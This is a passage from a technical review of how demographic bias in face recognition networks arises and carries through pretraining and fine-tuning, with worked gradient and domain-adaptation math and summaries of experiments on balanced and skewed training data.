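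Tian and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for white faces. The effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracies divided by the standard deviation across people, was 0.55 between white and Asian faces and 0.35 between white and Black faces. The difference between white and Black faces was not quite statistically significant, and the difference between Black and Asian faces was not significant either.

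The new layer had trained on equal numbers of people and photographs from each group, so the imbalance probably came from the frozen layers. The arithmetic of a last layer shows how this can happen. For each person k, the layer computes

score for person k = wₖ·h + bₖ

where h is the list of features from the frozen layers, and wₖ and bₖ are the numbers that training can change. If photographs of two people have features h₁ and h₂, their scores for person k differ by wₖ·(h₁ − h₂). When the frozen layers give the two people almost identical features, this difference is close to zero unless the weights are very large, and balanced data can't restore a distinction that the features lack. Guy and colleagues expect a similar result if researchers freeze a network that already recognises own-race faces well, because better recognition of other races would require new features.

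By contrast, in the study of children's expressions, the frozen features already separated the categories. In verification, retraining only the classifier leaves similarity scores unchanged for all groups, because the embedding comes from a layer below the classifier.

### Reversing the advantage

Tian and colleagues then retrained the network on three sets of roughly 105,000 photographs each. One set showed 304 white people, another showed 304 Asian people, and the third showed 152 of each. They tested each network on 200 other people, half of them white and half Asian, again after fitting a new last layer. They also repeated the training with two other objectives, focal loss and ArcFace, to check whether the standard objective was responsible for the bias.

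| Retrained on | Group with higher accuracy | Effect size, standard objective | Effect size, focal loss | Effect size, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White faces only | White | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Asian faces only | Asian | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Equal numbers | No significant difference | 0.16 | 0.13 | not given |

Changing the training faces reversed the advantage under all three objectives. Because the test faces stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training data caused most of the advantage. The implications for fine-tuning are less clear, because Tian and colleagues call the procedure retraining without making clear whether the weights started from pretrained or random values. If they were pretrained, photographs of 304 Asian people were enough to reverse an advantage learned from a mostly white collection. Otherwise, this is another experiment in training from scratch.

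With the standard objective, the effect size for the white advantage after white-only training was 0.18 larger than for the Asian advantage after Asian-only training. If the white test faces were slightly easier for any network, that would increase the first advantage and reduce the second. On that assumption, training had an effect of about 0.47 in each direction, and the easier faces added 0.09 in favour of white faces. But with only 100 people per group, each effect size has a standard error of about 0.14, so the asymmetry could easily be chance. It appeared under all three objectives, but this is little further evidence because all three tests used the same people.

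Tian and colleagues conclude that the network trained on equal numbers from each group showed no bias, but an effect size of 0.16 from a test this small is compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.44, which is larger than the Asian advantage they did detect. Kolla and Savadamuthu's balanced network, tested on thousands of pairs per group, did show a gap between Asian and Caucasian faces.

### Does crowding cause the errors?

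Tian and colleagues measured crowding in the original VGG-Face, using responses from the layer just below the classifier. They calculated how strongly each person's responses correlated with those of other people of the same race, and how far they were from the average of all the faces. White faces correlated least with one another and were furthest from the average. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that Caucasian faces were the most spread out in one of their network designs.

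The network tended to be more accurate on people whose faces were farther from the average face (correlation 0.58) and less accurate on those who looked more like others of the same race (correlation −0.46). Tian and colleagues conclude that distinctiveness explains the other-race effect in the network.

Differences between the races can't account for the whole correlation. Race explained only 5.6% of the variation in accuracy, which could produce a correlation of at most 0.24. People far from the average must therefore have been easier to identify within races too. This supports the general idea of face space, but the correlation comes mostly from differences between individuals, so it does little to explain the gap between groups.

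The comparison of Black and Asian faces conflicts with the explanation. Black faces were more crowded than Asian faces by both measures, so the network should have identified them less accurately. It did not, and the effect sizes imply that its average accuracy was slightly higher for Black faces.

A third factor could also produce the correlation. For example, someone with an unusual beard might lie far from the average and be easy to identify, however the other faces are spaced. The two measures also omit the scatter of each person's own photographs, the s in the formula above. A stronger test would spread one group's embeddings apart, leave the training faces unchanged and count the errors in every group. Tian and colleagues suggested developing algorithms that adjust face space this way but did not try one.

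They also didn't measure crowding in the three retrained networks, so their study doesn't show that Asian-only training spreads Asian faces apart, though other work suggests that it would. *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry* (2015) describes an early model trained on either Asian or Caucasian faces. Accuracy and the average distance between people were both greater for the race it had trained on. The published version, *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches*, reports that the Caucasian training set held only 55 people and that the photos of the two races came from different collections, so the model may partly have adapted to the photographs. Kolla and Savadamuthu's networks, trained on thousands of people per group, also placed strangers closer together when they belonged to an unfamiliar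 group.

Mixed training may integrate the two clusters as well as spread out the second. Guy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akbari and Dobs in which training on both Asian and white faces produced a single integrated space and substantially reduced the other-race effect.

### Race in the network and in the brain

If crowding arises during training, it helps to know which layers it affects. In *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023) showed VGG-Face 540 photographs of Asian, Black and white men and correlated each layer's responses to every pair of photographs. The early layers already distinguished the races to some extent, but the difference between same-race and different-race pairs was by far the largest in the last three layers. Those layers were also the best at distinguishing pairs of photographs of the same person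 from pairs of different people.

Race and identity therefore become most distinct in the same part of the network, so fine-tuning the late layers for one group could plausibly also shift its representations of other groups. The study did not retrain the network, so it can't show whether this happens. The network separated identities best for white faces, then Black, then Asian, which matches the order of average accuracies in the test by Tian and colleagues but again not the order that crowding predicts.

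Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues also compared the network's similarity scores with participants' judgements of whether two photographs showed the same person. The scores predicted the judgements best for white faces, whether the participants were Asian or white. The most likely reason is the network's training, because if the network truly matched human perception, its scores should have predicted Asian participants' judgements best for Asian faces.

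The researchers then scanned the brains of 28 East Asian and 29 white participants. In two regions that respond to faces, activity patterns were more consistent across participants for own-race faces than for other-race faces. This resembles an own-race advantage, but consistency across participants is a different measure from distance between faces.

A second measurement tests crowding more directly, using the fact that brain responses weaken when the same face appears repeatedly. If other-race faces are crowded together, a series of different ones should weaken the response almost as much as a repeated face does, so the contrast between repeated and changing faces should be larger for the viewer's own race. Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues found no such effect in any region. The contrast was largest for Asian faces in both groups of participants. If they had scanned only the Asian participants,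 this would have looked like an own-race effect. Researchers could make the same mistake with networks if they train them on only one group.

### Broad shading and fine detail

*Frequency Matters* examines whether leaving a group out of training changes which image frequencies affect a network's similarity scores. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying broad shading and high frequencies carrying fine detail. Huber, Boutros and Damer trained one network on all four groups in BUPT-Balancedface and four more, each with one group left out, then measured which frequencies affected each network's scores.

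They converted both photographs in a pair into frequencies, deleted one narrow band, and converted them back. If the network gives the original pair a score of s and the altered pair a score of s_b, the importance of band b is

importance of band b = |s − s_b| ÷ Σ|s − s_b|

with the sum running over all the bands, so that the importances for each pair add up to one. The table combines RFW accuracy with the main change in importance for the group left out.

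| Group left out | Accuracy on it, trained on all four (%) | Accuracy on it, left out (%) | Change for that group's faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9 | 80.3 | Low frequencies matter more, middle ones less |
| Asian | 93.3 | 84.0 | Lowest band matters less, another low band more |
| Caucasian | 95.7 | 90.9 | Low frequencies matter more |
| Indian | 94.0 | 90.2 | Low frequencies matter more |

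The accuracy losses of 3.9 to 12.7 points are close to those of Kolla and Savadamuthu's three-group networks, which makes the pattern across groups more credible. The frequency results suggest that a network not trained on a group usually relies more on broad shading to compare that group's faces. It may have learned too little about the finer details that distinguish them.

However, the balanced network also depended more on low frequencies for African faces and on high frequencies for Asian ones. These differences could come from the photographs themselves, since removing a frequency band affects images more when they contain more of it. Comparing two networks on the same photographs avoids this problem, so the changes in the table are better evidence than the differences between groups within one network.

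Results from two other networks make it hard to attribute the accuracy gap to frequency. Both had the same architecture, were trained on CASIA-WebFace, and scored almost the same on African faces (85.8% and 85.2%). Yet high frequencies mattered more for African faces than for other groups in the first network, and less in the second. Both networks also had accuracy gaps of more than eight points between their best and worst groups, but the importance of frequencies differed less between groups than in the networks trained without one group.

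The measure doesn't show whether a band helps. A band counts as important whether deleting it raises or lowers the score, and if deletion lowered the scores of matching and non-matching pairs equally, a new threshold would restore the original accuracy. The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data, as Huber and colleagues acknowledge, and the network may respond to them unusually. They conclude only that the differences in frequency "may be linked to bias", and leave for later work whether reducing those differences would reduce the accuracy gap.

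### Heat maps and cluster plots

Tian and colleagues also present a plot in which white faces appear more scattered than Asian and Black ones. They made it with t-SNE, a method designed to reduce long lists of numbers to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that such a plot can't reliably show how strongly the original data are clustered.

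The proof depends on how t-SNE turns distances into neighbourhoods. It gives point j a weight as a neighbour of point i of

exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σ exp(−dᵢₖ² ÷ 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, σᵢ is a scale chosen for point i, and the sum runs over all the other points k. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose faces within a cluster are 1 apart and faces in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.0 and 10.4. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

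t-SNE also adjusts the scale σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which tends to hide differences in density and makes crowding harder to judge. A t-SNE plot can suggest which faces are neighbours, and earlier proofs show that it displays clusters that are compact and well separated. Tian and colleagues' evidence for crowding comes from the distances they calculated before making the plot, and would be just as strong without it.

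Huber and colleagues point out that common heat-map methods highlight the parts of an image that lead a classifier to choose a category, whereas a face recogniser compares two embeddings. Newer methods instead track changes in the similarity score, but the results are inconsistent. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biased networks relied on a wider area of the face than a baseline network did, while Nagpal and colleagues saw the responsive region shrink after fine-tuning on one race. Both observations may be correct, since the networks and methods differed, but the size of the region is not a dependable sign of bias. Covering the highlighted region and counting errors in each group would test whether the network relies on that region to tell people apart.

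## Why the effects differ by direction

Crowding and heat maps describe how a network treats each group after training, but they don't explain why training on group A would change results for B by a different amount than training on B changes results for A. Analyzing a single training step gives part of the answer. If the step is very small, the two effects are equal, so any difference must come from the starting point, the length of training or how testers count errors.

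### One small step

Let θ stand for all the network's weights, and L_A and L_B for its average loss on each group, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient g_A lists the slope of L_A with respect to every weight, and g_B does the same for L_B. A training step on group A with step size η, the learning rate, moves the weights to

θ′ = θ − ηg_A

To first order, meaning for a step so small that the slopes hardly change along the way, B's loss changes by

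L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η g_A·g_B

The dot product g_A·g_B multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The step on A also lowers B's loss if the dot product is positive, but raises it if the dot product is negative, because the two groups then pull the weights in opposing directions. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives this formula and notes that A and B can be single examples or entire data distributions.

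The dot product of the two groups' gradients is the same in either order, so one small step on B changes A's loss by as much as the same size step on A changes B's. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) treats transfer and interference as symmetric for this reason. The trained groups' own gains can still differ, because a step on A lowers A's loss by η‖g_A‖², where ‖g_A‖ is the length of the gradient, and a step on B lowers B's loss by η‖g_B‖².

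### Starting from a pretrained model

Suppose group A made up a share p_A of the pretraining data and group B the remaining share p_B, and that pretraining ended at a minimum of the mixed loss p_A L_A + p_B L_B. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the weighted gradients cancel:

p_A g_A + p_B g_B = 0, and therefore g_B = −(p_A ÷ p_B) g_A

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* and conclude that the larger group has the shorter gradient. They tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs with about as many men as women, by repeating one sex's photographs up to 20 times. Men had the longer gradient without repetition, but the shorter one once their photographs were common enough. Under the equation, groups of equal size should have gradients of equal length, so the equation holds only roughly in real training.

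The remaining steps are derived here and are not a published result. Substituting g_B into the formula for one step on A shows that B's loss rises by η(p_A ÷ p_B)‖g_A‖², while A's falls by η‖g_A‖². Dividing the first by the second gives

rise in B's loss per unit gained by A = p_A ÷ p_B

If group A supplied 10% of the pretraining data and group B supplied 90%, then when the model is fine-tuned on A, B loses about 0.11 units (0.1 ÷ 0.9) for each unit A gains. When it is fine-tuned on B, A loses 9 units (0.9 ÷ 0.1) for each unit B gains.

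These ratios differ because the trained group's gain differs; one step on either group raises the other's loss by the same amount. An invented model with a single weight, θ, illustrates this. The minority's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and the majority's is ½θ². With shares of 10% and 90%, pretraining ends at θ = 0.1, close to the majority's ideal value of 0. The table gives the first-order estimate for one step of size 0.1 and the exact result of training until the trained group's loss reaches zero.

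| Training | Fall in trained group's loss | Rise in other group's loss | Rise per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on minority | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| One step on majority | 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 |
| Minority, to the end | 0.405 | 0.495 | 1.2 |
| Majority, to the end | 0.005 | 0.095 | 19 |

Training to convergence on the minority group raises the majority's loss five times as much as training to convergence on the majority raises the minority's loss. This is because the pretrained model was nearly ideal for the majority, so its performance there had more room to worsen. But for each unit of improvement in the group trained on, training on the majority raises the other group's loss far more. Two experimenters could therefore report opposite asymmetries from the same model if one trains to convergence and the other stops at a fixed improvement.

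The choice of optimiser also matters, because many optimisers rescale the gradient so that steps have similar lengths whatever its size. With steps of equal length, the first step on the majority would raise the minority's loss nine times as much as the first step on the minority would raise the majority's. Reporting changes as percentages also makes the effects differ by direction. A rise of 0.009 is about 2% of the minority's starting loss but 180% of the majority's. *MorphAct* (2026), which measures how single updates to a robot-control model affect its other tasks, also divides each change by the affected task's initial loss.

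### Where the calculation fails

Pretraining can minimize loss only on the data it used. If the fine-tuning data differs in recording style, camera or vocabulary, every group's gradient includes a shared part that adapts the model to the new material. When that part outweighs the differences between groups, the dot product of their gradients is positive and every group improves, as all four did in the Dutch table. But the first-order formula predicts that training on one group changes a second group's loss as much as training on the second changes the first's, so it can't explain why non-native adults gained far more from native children's speech than native children gained from non-native adults' speech.

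With more than two groups, some pairs can avoid conflict even at an exact minimum. The other groups' weighted gradients must add up to cancel A's, but one of them may still point the same way as A's.

Longer steps bring in curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. Writing H_B for the table of these rates for B's loss, the next approximation is

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η g_A·g_B + ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A

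The new term depends on the trained group's gradient and the other group's curvature, so it changes when the groups are swapped. In the one-weight example, it increases the loss that a minority step causes for the majority from 0.0090 to 0.0131, but increases the loss that a majority step causes for the minority only from 0.0090 to 0.0091.

A group with high curvature may lose accuracy after almost any change to the weights. Tran and colleagues saw something like this when they deleted a network's smallest weights without training on any particular group. Accuracy for white faces, 42% of the data, held steady or rose, while accuracy for the smallest group, 7% of the data, fell sharply. Their network classified ethnicity, so the deletions may simply have made it give ambiguous faces the most common label more often. For a fine-tuned recogniser, a useful control would move the pretrained weights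 in random directions by the same distance as fine-tuning did. If B still lost more accuracy than A, the asymmetry would be partly due to B's sensitivity to weight changes, not only to the training data.

The ratio is also unreliable when the pretrained model fits its training data almost perfectly, because both gradients are then close to zero and their lengths do little to predict what happens on new people. The same rise in loss can reduce accuracy far more in a group with many pairs near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, a fall of 0.02 in similarity turns a same-person pair that scored 0.41 into an error but leaves one that scored 0.70 correct.

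Training on one group can still affect another when the dot product of their gradients is near zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a study of language models trained on several subjects, found that the subjects' gradients could be nearly perpendicular across the whole model while consistently conflicting or agreeing within individual modules. Those effects cancel out in a single small step but may not over thousands of steps.

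Fine-tuned language models show effects that differ by direction. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of question from the same neuroscience papers and trained models on different mixtures of them. The effect of one type on another differed reliably from the reverse effect in 14 of 28 pairs for one model and 13 for another, and the two effects had opposite signs in three pairs for the first model and four for the second. Replacing an average question type with definitions raised accuracy on questions that need several reasoning steps by 5.3 points, while replacing one with the multi-step questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. A single small training step could not produce opposite signs in loss. However, every mixture had 6,000 examples, so including one type meant fewer of the others, and part of each effect comes from what was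 displaced.

### Distance between groups

Learning theory approaches the problem without following the training steps. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a classifier on one population, the target T, given its error on another, the source S. Apart from a term for estimating the distance from a finite sample, the bound is

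ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the two populations. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one population than on the other, and d(S,T) is twice the largest such difference between any two classifiers the learner could have chosen. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single classifier can achieve.

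To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on S by at most ½d. Their disagreement rate on S is at most the sum of their errors on S. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Both d and λ stay the same when S and T change places, so the effects can differ by direction only because the source error differs or because the true error falls below the bound by a different amount. The source error doesn't explain the difference in Kolla and Savadamuthu's face recognition results, because the network with the lower source error had the higher error on the other group. The network trained on Caucasian faces had 7.6% error on its own group and 25.5% on African faces, while the African-trained network had 10.2% on its own group and 13.2%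 on Caucasian faces. For the bound to hold for the Caucasian-trained network, ½d + λ must be at least 17.9 points. The bound for the African-trained network is then at least 28.1%, more than twice its actual error on Caucasian faces, so the theory allows the asymmetry but doesn't predict it. The table uses a separate threshold for each group, so the fit to the theory is only approximate.

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, also object that experimental results differ by direction while the earlier bounds do not. To fix this, they compare only classifiers that already do well on the source, so the distance depends on which population is the source. In one of their examples, one population fills a square and the other lies along a horizontal line through its middle. The correct rule separates left from right. A straight boundary learned from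 the square must be nearly vertical, so it also works on the line. A boundary learned from the line can be almost horizontal and still divide the line correctly, but it would then misclassify nearly half the square. The new distance is 0 from square to line and 1, its maximum, from line to square.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure direction with an exponent ρ such that

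(excess error on target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error on source)

where excess error is the amount above the best achievable and C is a constant. With C = 1 and an excess error of 1% on the source, ρ = 1 limits the excess on the target to 1%, but ρ = 2 allows 10%. They construct a case in which ρ is 1 in one direction and larger in the other because one population has few examples near the boundary between the two labels. In verification, such examples would be lookalikes and unflattering photographs of the same person. A training set without them could score well on its own group and still leave the boundary badly placed for another.

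### Distorted features

Fine-tuning on A can hurt B even when one model could be perfectly accurate on both. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple model, f(x) = vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x into features, and a final layer v, the head, turns the features into an answer. Pretraining supplies good features, but the head starts from zero or random values. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data, but the new head applies to every input.

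In an invented example, group A's input is (1, 0), group B's is (0, 1), and the right answer for both is 1. The pretrained feature weights are (1, 1) and the head starts at 0. Training only the head on A moves it to 1, which gives the right answer for both groups. Training both the head and the feature weights on A raises the head and A's feature weight until their product is 1. With very small steps, the square of A's feature weight minus the square of the head stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends with a feature weight of 1.27 and a head of 0.79. B's feature weight is still 1, so the answer for B is 0.79.

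For linear models, Kumar and colleagues prove that the error outside the training data stays above a fixed minimum throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. That minimum is positive if the pretrained features are good enough, and it rises as the initial head gets further from the right one. They then compare training methods on real images, using six training sets and ten test sets that differ from the training sets.

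| Method | Accuracy on the same kind of data (%) | Accuracy on different data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Training only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Training the head, then the whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The experiment closest to fine-tuning on one demographic group trained a model on satellite photographs of North America and tested it on photographs of North America, Africa and Europe. Compared with training only the head, full fine-tuning scored 7.4 points higher on North America and 4.6 points lower on Africa and Europe. Full fine-tuning also scored higher than training only the head on the two test sets that most resembled their training data.

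The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the accuracy figures. On one collection of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of image by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The familiar features moved more, as predicted, but the unfamiliar ones moved nearly as far, whereas in the linear model features in directions absent from training do not change. The comparison also uses a network whose features stayed frozen, so it does not measure forgetting of an earlier task.

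If the theory applies here, fine-tuning should harm face recognisers more than speech recognisers, because fine-tuning a face network on new people usually requires a new classification layer, while Whisper keeps its existing output layer. Training the new layer first would be an easy way to test this on faces. Kumar and colleagues did not swap their training and test data, and the mechanism does not by itself favour either group. The effects would differ by direction if one group's data covered more of the features that both groups need.

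### Telling the remaining causes apart

In the Dutch results, groups with more errors gained more, and a natural explanation is that they had more room to improve. This explains little about losses, because a group with few errors has more accuracy to lose. Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on one language and one benchmark at a time, using the same questions in 11 languages. The gain from training on another language depended mainly on which language was being tested. Romance languages gained 1.52 points on average, while Hindi and Bengali gained only 0.72. A lack of errors to correct does not explain the smaller gains, since the paper describes Hindi and Bengali as low-resource languages, where models usually have more room to improve.

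To test this explanation on speech, experimenters could match speakers from different groups by their error rates before fine-tuning. If native and non-native speakers who both start with a 40% error rate gain equally from a third group's data, room for improvement is enough to explain the difference. Experimenters should use separate recordings for matching speakers and measuring the gain, because speakers picked for unusually high error rates tend to have lower ones on a second test even without fine-tuning.

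Photograph or recording quality can affect both the training and test sides of a cross-group table. On the test side, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, compared same-person similarity scores for Caucasian and African American women in police photographs. They measured the gap between the groups' score distributions relative to their spread. Using only pairs in which both photographs had similar brightness, with equal numbers of pairs from each group, narrowed the gap by up to 46.8%. Choosing pairs by the pattern of light and dark across the face narrowed it by up to 57.6%. The network was the same throughout, so a good part of the original gap came from the photographs.

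Image quality doesn't fully explain the differences, though. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, point out that RFW does not control pose, brightness or image quality across groups. They built a test set from VGGFace2 that restricted all three to similar ranges across groups, and set the match threshold based on white men's false matches. Asian women's false match rate fell from 27 times that of white men in VGGFace2 to 16 times in the new test, while Black women's fell only from 31 times to 30.

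*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) shows for linear networks that noise in one task's training data can leak into another task trained alongside it. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe cases in which a classifier learns faster from clean source data than from the target's own noisy data. A direct test would degrade the training photographs of the group with better images until they match the other group's, then retrain the model. If quality explains why one group's data transfers better, its advantage should disappear in every column of the table, while the difficulty of the tests stays the same.

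Diversity within a group's data would have a different effect. Zhang and colleagues' example of a square and a line suggests that varied data should transfer well to narrow data, and narrow data poorly to varied data. An experimenter could test this by reducing the variety in the more varied group's data to match the other's, keeping the number of people and images fixed. If transfer dropped while image quality stayed the same, that would point to diversity as a cause. Variety is hard to measure, because a network trained mostly on one group represents the faces of other groups as too similar and would underestimate how varied they are. The measure would have to come from a network trained on both groups, or from people's judgements.

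The test may also be harder for one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits each group's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error of the typical prediction across training samples, variance is the error from differences between those samples, and noise is the error that remains whatever the learning method. Retraining on fresh samples of the same size reveals the variance, which may come from too few examples or from variety within the group. No training data can reduce the error below the noise. If 5% of B's test pairs had the wrong label, even a perfect recogniser would score 95%, and B would seem to gain less from any fine-tuning.

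Kolla and Savadamuthu's Asian-trained and Indian-trained networks both scored 10 points lower on African faces than on Caucasian ones, so most of the asymmetry between those two groups appears without training on either. The African-trained network showed no such drop on the same pairs, so the cause is more likely a lack of training on African faces than the difficulty of the pairs. Pretraining on even a modest number of African faces might therefore remove much of the asymmetry before fine-tuning begins.

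## Experiments that separate inherited bias from bias added later

A gap in error rates between groups in a fine-tuned model may come from the pretrained model, the new data, or both. Pretrained face networks often have large gaps already. In *Algorithmic Discrimination*, Serna, Morales and colleagues (2019) tested two widely used networks on photographs of 24,000 people. The better network, ResNet-50, had an error rate of 1.60% for men of European origin and 5.07% for women of East Asian origin. (The paper gives these as false match rates in its table but as equal error rates in its text.) If a developer fine-tuned that network on balanced data and still found a threefold gap, the gap probably came from the pretrained model.

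### Crossing pretrained models with fine-tuning sets

Testing every group before and after fine-tuning shows how much the gap between groups changed, but not how much it would have changed with different data. To find that out, experimenters can fine-tune each of several pretrained models on each of several data sets. The table below uses invented numbers to show the gap between two groups, in points.

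| | Before fine-tuning | After balanced data | After skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pretraining | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Skewed pretraining | 8 | 3 | 9 |

After fine-tuning on balanced data, the model with balanced pretraining has a gap of 1 point and the model with skewed pretraining has a gap of 3, so 2 points are inherited. Fine-tuning on skewed data instead gives the model with balanced pretraining a gap of 5, which is 4 points more. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both kinds of skew would have a gap of 7. Its gap is 9, so each skew increases the effect of the other. Someone who tested only that model would see its gap grow from 8 to 9 during fine-tuning and might conclude that the new data did little harm, although balanced data would have cut the gap to 3.

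Another control is a model trained from scratch on only the fine-tuning data. If it lacks a bias that both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model have, the bias must have come from pretraining. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, used this control to study models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. These models associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. The researchers fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with no tennis balls, and then pasted yellow circles onto the test images. The circles strongly skewed the answers of the fine-tuned models but not those of models trained only on CIFAR-10.

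### How much bias a model inherits

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) crossed pretrained models with fine-tuning sets in this way, updating every layer and training each model five times. Their models label objects and features such as hair colour but do not identify people, so the results apply to face recognition only by analogy.

They looked first at false associations with gender. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, and three comparison networks to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. Then they fine-tuned each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of faces without the attribute that the network wrongly labels as having it. For seven attributes, the gender-trained network ended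 up no more biased than the most biased comparison network. It was more biased for the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Networks inherited more bias when an attribute was closely linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender. More data usually reduced the effect. The gender-trained and comparison networks became about equally biased after fine-tuning on 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. But in a separate test on everyday scenes, where the data was chosen for its strong link between objects and gender, increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between the two kinds of network. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that relying on gender is still useful to a model when the data is this skewed.

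Their other experiment is closer to demographic imbalance. They grouped pairs of attributes into single categories, such as blond and brown hair into light hair. For each pair, they pretrained one network on only the first attribute and another on only the second, then fine-tuned both on equal numbers of each. The score was the area under the curve, this time comparing faces that have the attribute with faces that lack it. Averaged over 12 pairs, the network pretrained without an attribute scored 0.124 lower on it than the network pretrained with it after fine-tuning on 128 images, and 0.036 lower after 1,024. Eight times as much fine-tuning data removed about 70% of the inherited disadvantage, but the rest was still statistically significant.

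### Small changes to the fine-tuning set

Wang and Russakovsky tested how large a change in the data would offset this disadvantage. They began with datasets in which the kind missing from pretraining made up only 10% of the positive examples. Raising its share to 30%, a fairly small change, brought the network level with one pretrained on that kind in six of the 12 pairs with 128 images and in eight of the 12 with 1,024.

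They report a more striking result for household objects photographed around the world. When 10% of the 128 fine-tuning images came from this varied collection, a network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of the objects, and one pretrained on a more geographically diverse set recognised 13.1%. Increasing that share to 20% raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. These accuracies are very low. An answer counted as correct if the right object was among the model's top five guesses, and five random guesses from the 15 objects tested would include it a third of the time.

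Changing the data also strongly affected gender associations. In the eye-bag task, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. A network called MoCo, fine-tuned on data with the same proportion, had a false positive rate 46 points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% cut the difference to 27 points, while the area under the curve stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference fell to 5 points and the area to 0.85. Giving more weight to existing photographs instead of collecting new ones was less effective, leaving differences of 34 and 17 points.

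The experiment shows that a developer can reduce the total bias, whatever its source, without changing the pretrained model. It does not show how much of the bias was inherited, because the original fine-tuning data also linked eye bags to men, and a network could have learned the association from that data alone.

### Bias that survives balanced data

Salman and colleagues are less optimistic and report that inherited bias can survive fine-tuning on balanced data. They explain how with a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by weights w and turns the result into a probability p. If the correct label is y, either 0 or 1, one training step changes the weights by

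change in w = η(y − p)x

where η is the learning rate. The change is always a multiple of x. Let v be a pattern that never occurs in the fine-tuning data, so that x·v = 0 for every example. Then w·v stays exactly as pretraining left it, however long fine-tuning lasts. Deep networks are not linear, but the example suggests why a fine-tuning set with no men in it might do little to correct what a model has learned about men.

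In one experiment, researchers planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. When they retrained only the last layer for a new task, the square still disrupted the model's answers, even if they added squares at random to the new training images to break the association. Retraining every layer on these images removed the bias. Tian and colleagues' result fits this pattern. Their frozen network kept an advantage for white faces after they trained a new last layer on balanced data.

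Wang and Russakovsky think the two studies probably disagree because Salman's team froze layers. That may explain the result with yellow squares, but it can't explain an experiment on faces in Salman's paper. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using 10,000 photographs in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other photographs, with equal numbers of men and women in each age class. Even when they retrained every layer, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data. They plot the difference but don't state its size.

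Salman's team used about ten times as many images as Wang and Russakovsky did in most of their tests, so a shortage of fine-tuning data is not the reason either. The choice of task is a more likely reason. The age network had already learned the task it was fine-tuned on, so it could keep much of its old method, including the reliance on gender, and still do well. The gender-trained network had to learn to recognize earrings or eye bags from scratch.

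The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that models can inherit bias when every layer is retrained, and Wang and Russakovsky's evenly divided sets also left a disadvantage. They add that a developer may need to overcorrect with an uneven set to offset it. Neither team tried overcorrecting on a network like the age classifier, with the same bias built into the same task. Fine-tuning that classifier on sets with more and more old women and young men would show whether data alone can remove the bias.

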